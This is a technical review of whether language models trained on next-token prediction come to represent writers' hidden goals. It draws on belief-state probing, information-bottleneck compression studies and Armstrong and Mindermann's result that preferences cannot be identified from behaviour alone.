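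An ideal predictor can also discard a lot about people's goals. If one fraudster wants the money for gambling and another wants it for rent, but they write the same things with the same frequencies, the predictor can use the same state for both. The woman with the broken washing machine asks for a replacement but would rather have a refund. The predictor can merge her with customers who prefer a replacement if the text always ends with her letter. But if the text sometimes continues with the shop offering her a choice and her answer, the predictor has to keep any hint of her preference in the letter.

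### Does training on the next token teach this?

One objection is that pretraining scores a model on one token at a time, so it seems not to reward the model for representing anything beyond the next token.

The log loss on a continuation is the sum of the losses on its tokens, each predicted from the text before it, so every later token counts. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point out that any difference between two distributions over the future eventually becomes a difference in some next-token prediction. A predictor that has discarded that difference by then will do worse.

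This argument is a proof for recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward from token to token. It is weaker for transformers, which can access earlier positions directly. A transformer could predict the weather sentence without using the inheritance sentence, then use the inheritance sentence later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

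Shai et al. (2024) trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, which are sources that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. Because they had designed the sources, they could calculate the ideal predictor's belief state after any sequence, meaning the probability it assigns to each hidden state. They then used linear regression to look for those probabilities in the network's representations.

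Their first source had three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used regression to find a plane in the network's 64-dimensional final layer where the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared on data held out of the regression, and it collapsed to the centre of the triangle when they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs.

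However, each belief state of that source has its own next-token prediction, so the network might have represented only the predictions. RRXOR provides a better test because many of its 36 distinct belief states share their next-token predictions. For example, suppose the preceding bits establish that a new group of three is starting. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the next-token predictions are the same. But if the second bit is 1, the third will be 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1.

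The transformer distinguished between belief states even when they shared the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations for every pair of belief states. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), but matched those between the next-token probabilities much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The comparison somewhat favours the belief states, because the regression had used them as its target. Still, if the activations had contained only next-token probabilities, no regression could have separated belief states that share them.

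For RRXOR, no single layer represented the belief states well, including the final one. The regression recovered them only from the activations of all the layers joined together. Shai and colleagues explain that the final layer only has to produce the next-token prediction, so distinctions that don't affect that prediction can disappear before that layer. A probe applied only to the final layer could therefore miss a writer's goal.

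Prediction also doesn't require the beliefs to be in a form that a linear probe can read. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. The finding that trained networks represent them linearly is an observation about training, and might not hold elsewhere. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

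### From toy sources to language

The sources in these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. In real text, the writer's identity, purpose, mood and subject can all vary at once, and a belief state over every combination would have far more dimensions than any model's representations. Shai and colleagues conclude that a language model would have to compress this belief state, and they leave open what the compression discards.

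Hidden causes take much less space to represent when they vary independently. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that a model can then represent a separate belief about each cause, in directions at right angles to each other, without losing information. Five independent causes with three possible values each have 243 combinations, but the five separate beliefs need only ten dimensions. Goals are seldom independent of everything else, though, since a fraudster's tone, for example, depends on his goal.

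*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* provides the strongest evidence from larger models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight language models sequences of 20,000 letters, such as F Q V F Q, generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them and had to work out the pattern from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the ideal belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model.

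Those scores overstate the result, because for most of the sources the probes also did surprisingly well on sequences with little or no hidden structure. A more informative measure is how much better the activations predicted the belief states than the correct next-token probabilities did. The activations did better for two of the four families of sources, the result varied for a third, and for the fourth the two are mathematically equivalent. In most cases, the size of the advantage closely tracked what the theory predicted.

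Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations directly, replacing the belief at the last ten positions with one from a different sequence. The model's output shifted towards the prediction that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The model therefore uses at least part of the belief. But a belief state includes the next-token prediction, and changing that part alone could explain the shift. The rest of the belief is the part that would matter during the weather sentence, and whether it influences later predictions is unresolved.

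(The models' outputs were also less accurate than their activations would have allowed. In most cases, a simple readout trained on the activations of a middle layer predicted the next letter better than the model itself did.)

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses ordinary prose with an added hidden variable, which is closer to English than sequences of three letters. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents and, at each token, nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents alone and probed it for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the eight directions.

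The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which had full access to the model that generated the text. A second model, trained on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the score therefore came from identifying a direction by its recent effects on the text, and only the remaining 0.08 seems to come from learning which directions tend to follow which.

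This is a modest result, but the hidden variable was hard to detect. Each token carried only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about it, and the new model was given no indication that it existed. A writer's purpose can likewise slightly change the odds of many words without appearing in any of them. But people's purposes usually last longer than 20 tokens and affect what a text is about as well as its choice of words, and these differences could matter.

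The evidence is thinner still for hidden causes that occur naturally in language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search through a pretrained model for groups of features arranged the way belief states should be. It highlights two candidates but calls them preliminary, and it leaves the question open for causes such as a passage's type of discourse. A writer's goal would be at least as hard to test, because nobody can calculate an ideal predictor's beliefs about real letters.

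## Do trained language models compress in the way the theory describes?

The information bottleneck describes the best trade-off between keeping information about the past and predicting the future, but pretraining doesn't guarantee that a network reaches it. The best evidence that language models come close relies on a coarse measure of how their representations spread out. By that measure, large models lose information about their input late in training. But probes on finished models still find many details that the task doesn't need, so a fall in the measure doesn't show that any particular detail is gone.

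### The dispute over a compression phase

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that training moves a deep network towards the bottleneck's bound in two phases. The layers first gain information about the correct output (the fitting phase), then lose information about the input that the output doesn't depend on (the compression phase). Tishby and Zaslavsky expected this loss to explain why networks do well on examples they haven't seen.

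Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their small network sorted 4,096 input patterns into two classes. They divided the range of each unit's output into bins and calculated the mutual information between the input and the binned outputs. The mutual information rose at first and later fell, and they attributed the fall to the random sampling of examples during training.

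Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code, then changed one component. They replaced tanh, a function whose output levels off at −1 and 1, with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared. It had appeared with tanh because, as a single tanh unit's weight grows, nearly every input produces an output close to −1 or 1. Those outputs land in the two end bins, so the binned output carries only about 1 bit of information about the input. The outputs within each end bin still differ slightly, and without the binning they would identify the input as well as before.

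The experiments also did not support the other parts of the theory. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step compressed about as much as those trained on random samples. A tanh network trained on too little data compressed but still overfitted, and ReLU and linear networks generalised without compressing.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if a tanh network has no internal noise, its mutual information with a discrete input equals the input's entropy for practically any weights. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, that is 12 bits throughout training, so a fall in the binned measure can't be a fall in mutual information. They then added a little noise to each unit so that mutual information could fall. In some networks it did, because training pulled inputs of the same class together until the noise made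 them hard to tell apart. The binned measure tracked this clustering. But clustering didn't seem necessary for good performance, since a version with constrained weights showed almost no compression and generalised slightly better.

Tanh isn't the only possible cause of compression. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) used estimators that adapt to a network's activity and found compression even in networks whose activation functions don't level off. The amount of compression varied a lot with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

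A network can also lose information about some inputs even when its total information about them all doesn't fall. In another experiment by Saxe and colleagues, 30 inputs mattered to the task and 70 were noise. The network's information about all the inputs together showed no compression phase, but its information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose and then fell while it was still learning from the other 30.

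### Following a language model through training

Conklin and colleagues looked for the two phases in OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They studied models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from C4, a broad web crawl.

Binning every dimension of models this large would take far too much memory. They used a "soft-entropy" estimator instead, which works like this:

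1. Scale each representation to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Pick 100 random reference directions and divide each representation among them, with the largest shares going to the closest ones.
3. Average the shares over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the result. It is high when representations spread out and low when they bunch together.
4. Repeat step 3 for the tokens that share a label, such as every occurrence of "refund". The average drop in entropy is the estimated mutual information between the label and the representation.

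Complexity is the estimated information about the input, I(X;Z), and expressivity is the estimated information about the output, I(Y;Z). Each estimate is divided by its maximum, log 100, and averaged over all layers.

Ideally, X would be all the text so far and Y all the text to come. But most long passages occur only once, which makes it impossible to average over repeated cases. Conklin and colleagues therefore "back off" to n-grams, here runs of one to four tokens, for both X and Y.

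In the 7B model, expressivity and complexity both rose early in training. As the next-token loss began to level off, complexity started a long decline, and the ratio of expressivity to complexity rose towards 1. The 32B model behaved similarly. The 1B model also showed the early rise, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from a ratio of 1. The 7B result also held with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and with two other collections of text.

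With runs of three or four tokens, expressivity fell along with complexity, whereas the theory predicts that a network keeps its information about the output. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because the text before and after a given point comes from nearly the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without the other.

Larger models don't always compress more. In Pythia, another family with public checkpoints, the 1.4B model compressed, but the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues infer that the larger Pythia model needed more training and that a small model can compress a small corpus. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and few developers publish the checkpoints needed to test it.

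Most of the measured information concerned the current token and the three before it. Larger models had proportionally less information about the current token and more about its context.

They also measured 75 finished models, most of which had a ratio near 1. Across 47 of them, the ratio correlated with average scores on six benchmarks (r = 0.52). Complexity alone correlated negatively with scores (r = −0.38), and expressivity alone had almost no correlation with them (r = 0.08). The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (r = 0.07), but the amount of information about raters' preferences did.

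### How near is the bound?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models learn an optimal compression of their training data. Their evidence is weaker than that.

A ratio of 1 corresponds to the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), which they call the bound. They acknowledge in a footnote that the true frontier can be lower. In the earlier example of letters with two possible openings, remembering the opening takes 1 bit and saves 0.53 bits, and a noisy memory saves at most 0.64 bits for each bit it keeps, so the optimal code is well below the line. A ratio of 0.6 could therefore mean either that a model wastes memory or that the text is hard to predict.

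The line is a limit only when X covers everything the model computed the representation from, because a representation can't contain more information about the future than about its full input. A short n-gram leaves out some of that input. In "I would like a", the representation at "a" also depends on the three words before it, which help predict "refund". If X is just the token "a", expressivity can exceed complexity, so a ratio of 1 no longer marks the optimum. Some of the four-token estimates did cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data and the models' closeness to the bound.

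Short n-grams also make the result hard to apply to human goals. Someone who writes a letter to empty an old man's bank account reveals that goal through combinations of sentences, which are too long to fit in four tokens. As a model reads the letter, its representations could carry less information about individual tokens and more about the fraud, but Conklin and colleagues assign longer context to a residual that they don't break down.

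The estimator is also very coarse. The entropy of a distribution over 100 reference directions is at most 6.6 bits, and the highest token-level complexity among the finished models was 0.15 of that maximum, or about 1 bit. Yet a model's representations can identify tokens exactly, and picking one token out of 50,000 can take more than 15 bits. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed 97.5% of a set of 10-token web passages without error from GPT-2's final-layer representations, using the representation at every position, as Nikolaou and colleagues did in their exact reconstructions. Versions of their search that used less compute made more mistakes, mostly on common function words, but recovered content words almost perfectly. The soft-entropy estimate is therefore better read as a measure of how representations cluster than of how much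 information they contain. Averaging over layers makes the estimate even less precise, because a fall in one layer can cancel out a rise in another.

The correlation between compression and benchmark scores doesn't show that one causes the other, because better data and longer training could increase both. Conklin and colleagues also calculated the correlation with parameter count held constant, but that doesn't rule out differences in data or training methods. The 47 models come from only six families, so they provide fewer than 47 independent tests.

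*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports a more informative experiment, which changes the amount of compression by switching a model between memorising and compressing during training. In GPT-2 pretraining, the method halved the entropy of the representations and improved the prediction loss by 4.8%. This suggests that compression can help a small model, though the switching might have helped in some other way.

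### What remains after a one-word answer

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models (language models that also accept images) yes-or-no questions about pictures of three to ten simple objects. A typical question was whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Each answer requires only 1 bit of output, which makes it easy to check what else a model keeps.

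The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream, which is the representation passed from layer to layer, and on the logits, which are the scores the model turns into next-token probabilities. Both were taken from the moment before the model answered. The researchers also ran a version with ordinary photos, in which the probe had to detect whether a person was present although the question was about something else.

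| What the probe looked for | Guessing | Residual stream, best layer | Top 2 logits | Top 66–82 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 78–85% | 14% | 75–85% |
| Shape of that object | 33% | 100% | 34–37% | 96–98% |
| Size of that object | 50% | 83–89% | 55–56% | 72–81% |
| Two properties of background objects | 50% | 77–87% | 50% | 59–70% |
| Two other properties of background objects | 50% | 56–67% | 50% | 50–51% |
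| Person in a photo | 50% | 93–94% | 50% | 73–84% |

The ranges cover the three models. The top two logits, in effect the scores for "yes" and "no", contained little beyond the answer and some information about whether the image was blurred or noisy, which can affect the answer. The scores of a few dozen other tokens contained much more information, even though the question allowed only two answers.

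The probes could recover properties that the question never mentioned, such as the size of the sphere when the question specified only its colour. In the logits, however, they recovered the mentioned properties more accurately. The models therefore retain task-relevant information better as they compute the output, but they discard much less than an optimal bottleneck for a yes-or-no answer would.

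Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the residual stream as highly predictive of every aspect of the image. This is fair for the object in the question, except for its position. But on one of the four background properties, the probes scored only 56% and 57% in two of the models, and on another they scored only 60–65% across all three. The labels may partly explain these low scores. They recorded whether at least one background object had a given property, which is nearly always true for a common property in a crowded scene, so a probe has few negative examples to learn from.

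### Why residual connections resist discarding

In a plain network, a layer receives a representation h and passes on f(h), so whatever the function f ignores is gone. Transformers have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input:

h_next = h + f(h)

Whatever f ignores now stays in h. To erase a detail, a layer has to isolate it and add its exact negative. Training encourages that only if the detail interferes with prediction or if storing something else in its place would be more useful.

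The same equation shows how slowly differences between inputs can fade. Suppose two inputs have representations a distance D apart, and their outputs from f differ by at most cD, where c is less than 1. After the addition, the representations are still at least (1 − c)D apart. If c = 0.1 in every layer, at least 4% of the original distance remains after 30 layers. Layers in trained transformers don't have to meet this condition, so residual connections make it harder to discard differences but don't prevent it.

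Later layers can also make a detail harder to detect without removing it. If a hint about a refund contributes 1 unit to a vector that grows from 10 units long to 100, the hint's share falls from a tenth to a hundredth. A method that uses only the direction of the whole vector would barely detect the hint. A probe could still detect it, as long as the later additions didn't vary much in the hint's direction.

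Fedzechkina and colleagues mention another reason to expect incomplete compression: a general-purpose model doesn't have one fixed target. After asking about a blue sphere, a user might ask how many cubes there are, and a model that had discarded the cubes couldn't answer. This explains why the model should keep information about the cubes somewhere, but not why that information remains readable at the position where the model outputs "yes" or "no", since a transformer can attend to the image again when the next question comes.

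### Can both findings be right?

The two findings don't strictly conflict. Conklin and colleagues followed text models through training and measured how their representations bunched together. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested models that also process images, and only after training, so their results don't show whether the same details were easier to read earlier in training.

The most likely way to reconcile the two experiments' results is that a coarse measure of the whole space can fall while a faint direction remains readable. Neither experiment tested this inference, but a calculation shows that the two kinds of measurement can differ greatly.

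Training could lower the measured complexity of a model's representations by bunching them together in many directions, while a person's preference stayed just as readable along another direction. For example, representations in the 32B OLMo2 model have 5,120 dimensions. Suppose they are scaled to length 1 and point in random directions, except that they shift by 0.02 along one direction if a letter's writer would prefer a refund, and by 0.02 the opposite way if not. The ordinary spread along any single direction is 1/√5120, or about 0.014, so a linear probe along the right direction would identify the preference 92% of the time. That is about 0.6 bits of information if the two groups are equally common. The estimator would register roughly 0.003 bits at most, because its 100 random reference directions are nearly at right angles to this one.

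(Real representations don't point in random directions, so the exact figures would differ.)

Running both methods on the same checkpoints could test this reconciliation. If it is right, probes for details that the current task doesn't need should stay accurate while complexity falls. If their accuracy falls too, the compression phase makes such details harder to extract, even if a perfect decoder could still recover them.

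Neither result would show what happens to a hint that is faint from the start. Clustering can bring the model's representations of two kinds of letter so close together that rounding in its arithmetic blurs the difference. How far apart training keeps them depends largely on how much the difference helps predict the text.

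## How much is a writer's goal worth to a predictor?

An ideal predictor keeps track of a writer's goal whenever the goal affects later text. A trained model has limited capacity and many other patterns to learn, so it matters how many bits the goal saves. Knowing the goal in advance saves a limited number of bits over a whole text, however long the text is, but failing to track the goal adds a little to the loss at every word the goal affects, so the total added loss keeps growing.

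### Knowing the goal and keeping track of it

Imagine three predictors reading the same text, X₁ to Xₙ. The informed predictor knows the goal G before the first word. The tracking predictor doesn't, but it updates its probabilities for each goal as it reads. The blind predictor knows how often writers in general choose each word, but can't use earlier words to work out the goal. To keep the sums simple, suppose that earlier words are no further help to someone who knows the goal. The differences in total loss are then:

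tracking − informed = I(G; X₁…Xₙ) ≤ H(G)

blind − informed = I(G; X₁) + I(G; X₂) + … + I(G; Xₙ)

The first difference is bounded. The tracking predictor starts by assigning the actual goal g some probability p(g), so it assigns the text at least p(g) times the probability that the informed predictor does. It therefore needs at most log₂(1/p(g)) more bits than the informed predictor, however long the text is. The second difference is unbounded because the blind predictor makes the same small mistake at every word.

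Suppose half the people who write to a shop want a refund and half want a repair, but they never say which. At every tenth word, they choose between two wordings. People who want a refund choose the first wording 60% of the time, and people who want a repair choose it 40% of the time, so the two wordings are equally common overall. Knowing the writer's goal reduces a predictor's average loss at each of these words by 1 − H(0.6) = 0.029 bits, where H(0.6) is the entropy of a 60/40 choice.

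| Words in the text | Cost of ignoring the goal | Cost of having to infer it | Saved by tracking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 1,000 | 2.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 2 bits |
| 10,000 | 29 bits | 1 bit | 28 bits |

In a 100-word letter, tracking the writer's goal barely improves prediction, because the letter ends before the predictor can infer the goal with much confidence. After 1,000 words, its best guess at the goal is right about 98% of the time. From then on, it predicts nearly as well as the informed predictor, while the blind predictor continues to do worse.

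These amounts are tiny. At 3 bits a word, the 1,000-word letter takes 3,000 bits, so tracking the goal reduces the loss by less than 0.1%. The share is probably even smaller for real English, since *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives the usual estimate of about 1 bit per character, or five or six bits a word. But the saving recurs in every text of the kind. Over a million such letters it adds up to 2 million bits, though the total is far smaller for a rare situation.

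### Which goals are worth learning

The value of a goal to a predictor falls quickly as the goal's effect on wording weakens. For small shifts from 50/50, the value is proportional to the square of the shift, so a 55/45 choice is worth a quarter as much as a 60/40 choice. A 90/10 choice is worth 18 times as much as a 60/40 choice.

How long the goal lasts also matters. If a writer had ten unrelated goals in turn, for 100 words each, tracking them would save 0.4 bits over the 1,000 words instead of 2, even if the predictor knew when each one began. A goal that never affects the wording is worth nothing to a predictor, and a well-disguised one is worth little. The better a con artist imitates an honest cousin, the less a predictor gains by representing the con artist's goal.

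Training therefore favours goals that are common, last a long time and have a large effect on what people write.

### The argument that prediction requires inferring intent

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models trained only on text learn to infer what writers are trying to communicate. In his account, people's beliefs and desires lead them to form intentions, which lead them to write. If a writer has just declared that rutabagas are sentient, predicting the next sentence well requires some idea of what else a person with that belief would say. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

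Andreas based his demonstration on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, and a linear probe on its state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. When he started the network in the average state for the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

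The 98% accuracy is probably the best possible. If each token is a whole proposition and the two sets are equal in size with no overlap, an ideal observer would also be right 98% of the time after five propositions. It would be wrong only when a writer who believes both sets has so far drawn on just one, which happens in one in 16 of such writers' articles.

But the encyclopedia is an easy case. On the same assumptions, knowing the author's type saves two thirds of a bit per proposition, 23 times as much as knowing the goal saves at each affected word in the letters. Tracking the type saves about 5 bits over only ten propositions. So the experiment shows that a network can learn to infer a hidden author when doing so greatly improves its predictions, but it provides little evidence about a goal that saves 2 bits in 3,000.

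Andreas is cautious about real models. His evidence includes an experiment in which a prompt attributing the answers to a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. He thinks such results show limited aspects of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks, not general-purpose representations. He notes that some text has no communicative intention behind it, that all his examples are in English, and that a person's full set of beliefs and goals would not fit in a context window (then a few thousand tokens). He also doubts that a network of fixed depth can do all the planning that leads from a goal to a choice of words.

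The most important caveat here seems to be that nobody labels the author's intention during training. Andreas points out that models often learn the wrong variable when they have to discover a hidden one without labels. When the intention improves prediction so little, a model could easily learn something that correlates with it instead, like the topic.

### When the text states the goal

Many writers say outright what they want. If a letter opens with "I am writing to ask for a refund", a transformer can attend to that sentence while predicting the rest of the letter, so it gets no practice at inferring the goal from subtler signs.

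Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied a controlled version of this question in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained transformers on sentences from 32 artificial grammars. For some models, half the training sentences began with labels that identified the grammar. These models had a much lower loss than models trained without labels when the labels were also present at test time. Without labels at test time, the losses were almost identical, differing by at most 0.0005 at any position measured.

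However, the models had learned different things. Probes on the models trained with full labels identified the grammar from the first five tokens of a sentence at about chance, while probes on the models trained without labels did better. Given five tokens to continue, the models trained with full labels never produced a grammatical sentence, whereas the others did so 81% of the time. With 25 tokens, the two were about equal. Higuchi and colleagues argue that labels make each grammar easier to learn but leave the model worse at working out which one applies.

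Something similar happens with web pages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each page's domain name before its text. The last tenth of training omits the names, because models trained only on pages with names do worse when the names are missing.

A model's loss is an unreliable measure of its grasp of goals. Two models can have almost the same average loss even when only one of them can infer a hidden variable, such as the writer's goal, from a few words.

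### What a stated intent saves in real conversations

Researchers usually report measurements on real text as perplexities. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, so halving perplexity lowers the loss by one bit per token.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring a goal's value directly. They trained UserLM-8b, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write the user's side of conversations with chatbots. They measured its perplexity on real users' messages with and without a short summary of what the user wanted.

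| Conversations | Perplexity without the intent | Perplexity with it | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (same source as the training data) | 5.60 | 4.33 | 0.37 bits |
| PRISM (a different source) | 14.92 | 7.42 | 1.0 bit |

These savings are more than a hundred times the letters' average of 0.003 bits a word, but a summary contains much more than a choice between two goals. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each summary after reading the whole conversation. It was told to leave out specific details, but even a general summary reveals the topic. A summary that mentions a broken washing machine makes the word "drum" more likely whether the customer wants a refund or a repair.

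The first bound also limits how long such a saving can last. A 15-word summary at 5 bits a word contains about 75 bits, so it could save an ideal predictor 0.37 bits per token for only about 200 tokens. Any further saving would have to come from the model predicting less well than an ideal predictor when it has no summary. UserLM-8b probably does predict somewhat less well in that case, because it was trained with summaries. Naous and colleagues found that models trained without summaries also predicted better when given one, but improved less.

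The conversation already contains some of the information that a stated intent provides. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a model predicted the intent behind a user's next message with 71% accuracy from the user's profile and the dialogue so far. A model that could read the message itself reached 88%. Both were scored against experts' labels.

Labels with fewer possible values seem to save very few bits. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested three kinds of information about web pages during pretraining. Full web addresses lowered perplexity, but quality scores and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. This roughly fits the first bound. A label with 32 equally likely values can save at most 5 bits over a whole document, whereas a web address identifies the site and often includes the page's title.

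### Is it the person or the topic?

A person's earlier writing contains evidence about their lasting aims and values, along with their vocabulary, interests and habits. *Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) introduced HaRT, a version of GPT-2 that carries a running summary of an author's earlier social media posts. On posts by 2,000 people who were not in its training data, HaRT's perplexity was 26.11, compared with 48.51 for a GPT-2 trained on the same data one post at a time, which is a reduction in loss of 0.9 bits per token.

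This saving is mostly of the second kind, from no longer treating every post as a fresh start. Over 8,000 tokens it would come to more than 7,000 bits, whereas picking out one person from 100,000 takes only 17. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the author. HaRT also had much more text to work from, including earlier posts on the same subject, and more history lowered its perplexity further. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports a similar effect in ordinary prose, where the code length often keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. Either a lasting goal or a recurring name could produce that pattern.

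Authors clearly influence their text in ways that don't depend on topic. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on one novelist each, and the model trained on a held-out book's author always predicted that book best. When they replaced every content word with the same marker, leaving only words like "the" and "of", the models still learned reliable differences for five of the eight authors. Habits like these make text easier to predict without revealing anything about the author's goals.

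Larger models don't automatically use an author's history. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) put people's earlier writing into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B. Performance improved on three tasks and got worse on three. Fine-tuning with the history worked better and raised scores on all four tasks that involved predicting a reviewer's rating. Even then, one reviewer's long record of complaints led the model to predict one star for a four-star review.

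*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful attempt to separate the person from the topic, though it measures accuracy instead of perplexity. A model assigned news articles to categories with the help of six earlier articles from the same user. This history improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points over a model trained without any. Removing the history only at test time made the gain appear to be 4.8 points, which is a reason to suspect that the gains from stated intents are inflated as well.

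Replacing the user's history with a random person's cut accuracy by 10.1 points. Another person's history is usually about other things, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model had learned a lot about the individual. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) nevertheless draws that kind of conclusion from a similar swap. Romanova and colleagues found that the category labels of the six articles, without any text, reproduced 86% of the gap. With a synthetic history built from other people's articles and matched for category and content, the gap shrank to 0.9 points. For users the model hadn't seen in training, their own history beat a similar person's by only 0.65 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

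The result makes it hard to treat HaRT's 0.9 bits as the value of knowing the author. But sorting news articles is a narrow task, and a person's aims may matter more to how they write than to an article's category. A fairer test would give HaRT the posts of someone else with the same interests and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

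## Does predicting what people do reveal what they want?

People's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they go about getting it. Many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour, so a model could predict everything people do and write without identifying what any of them wants. But people often explain each other's behaviour in writing, and a language model might learn to explain it in the same way. The mathematics allows this but doesn't guarantee it.

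### Four explanations of one request

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, with its mistakes and biases, and turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A pair (p, R) explains someone's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows.

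The woman with the broken washing machine asks for a replacement. At least four pairs would lead her to do that (the rewards are invented):

| Planner | Reward for a refund | Reward for a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the highest reward | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 |
| Fixed rule: asks for a replacement whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 |
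| Rational, but believes the shop never gives refunds | 2 | 1 |

The last row is the true one. The other three can be constructed for any policy. In the rational pair, whatever the person does gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. The anti-rational pair reverses both the rewards and the way the planner chooses. In the fixed-rule pair, the planner contains the whole policy and every reward is zero.

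Watching her for longer doesn't help, because each of these pairs can reproduce her policy in every situation. The probability of any text x depends on the pair only through the policy:

P(x | p, R) = P(x | p(R))

If two combinations of a goal and a planning method produce the same policy, then by Bayes' rule, no amount of text from that policy changes the odds between them. Both also give the same next-token loss, so an ideal predictor can merge goals that produce the same text.

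Guessing the wrong pair could do a lot of harm. Regret is how far a result falls short of the best achievable one. Whatever an AI does on a person's behalf, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by applying an earlier theorem.

Two sensible planners can also produce the same behaviour from opposite rewards, without anything as implausible as an anti-rational customer. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one other hand can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that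 beats hers.

Armstrong and Mindermann write out an algorithm for each version of Alice, and we could tell them apart by reading the code, if the variables mean what their names suggest. But a language model gets Alice's words, not the workings of her brain. Seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if we already assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

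The usual remedy, when many explanations fit, is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Their argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who has a pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself.
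2. The rational, anti-rational and fixed-rule pairs each add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A sensible pair also has to specify which behaviour is a mistake, and how big a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to include the size of that effect, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This takes extra information, so the sensible pair is more complex.

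They prove the first two steps for any reasonable programming language, though what counts as reasonable is an open problem. The third step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Without it, the sensible pair might rank equal to the silly ones instead of below them.

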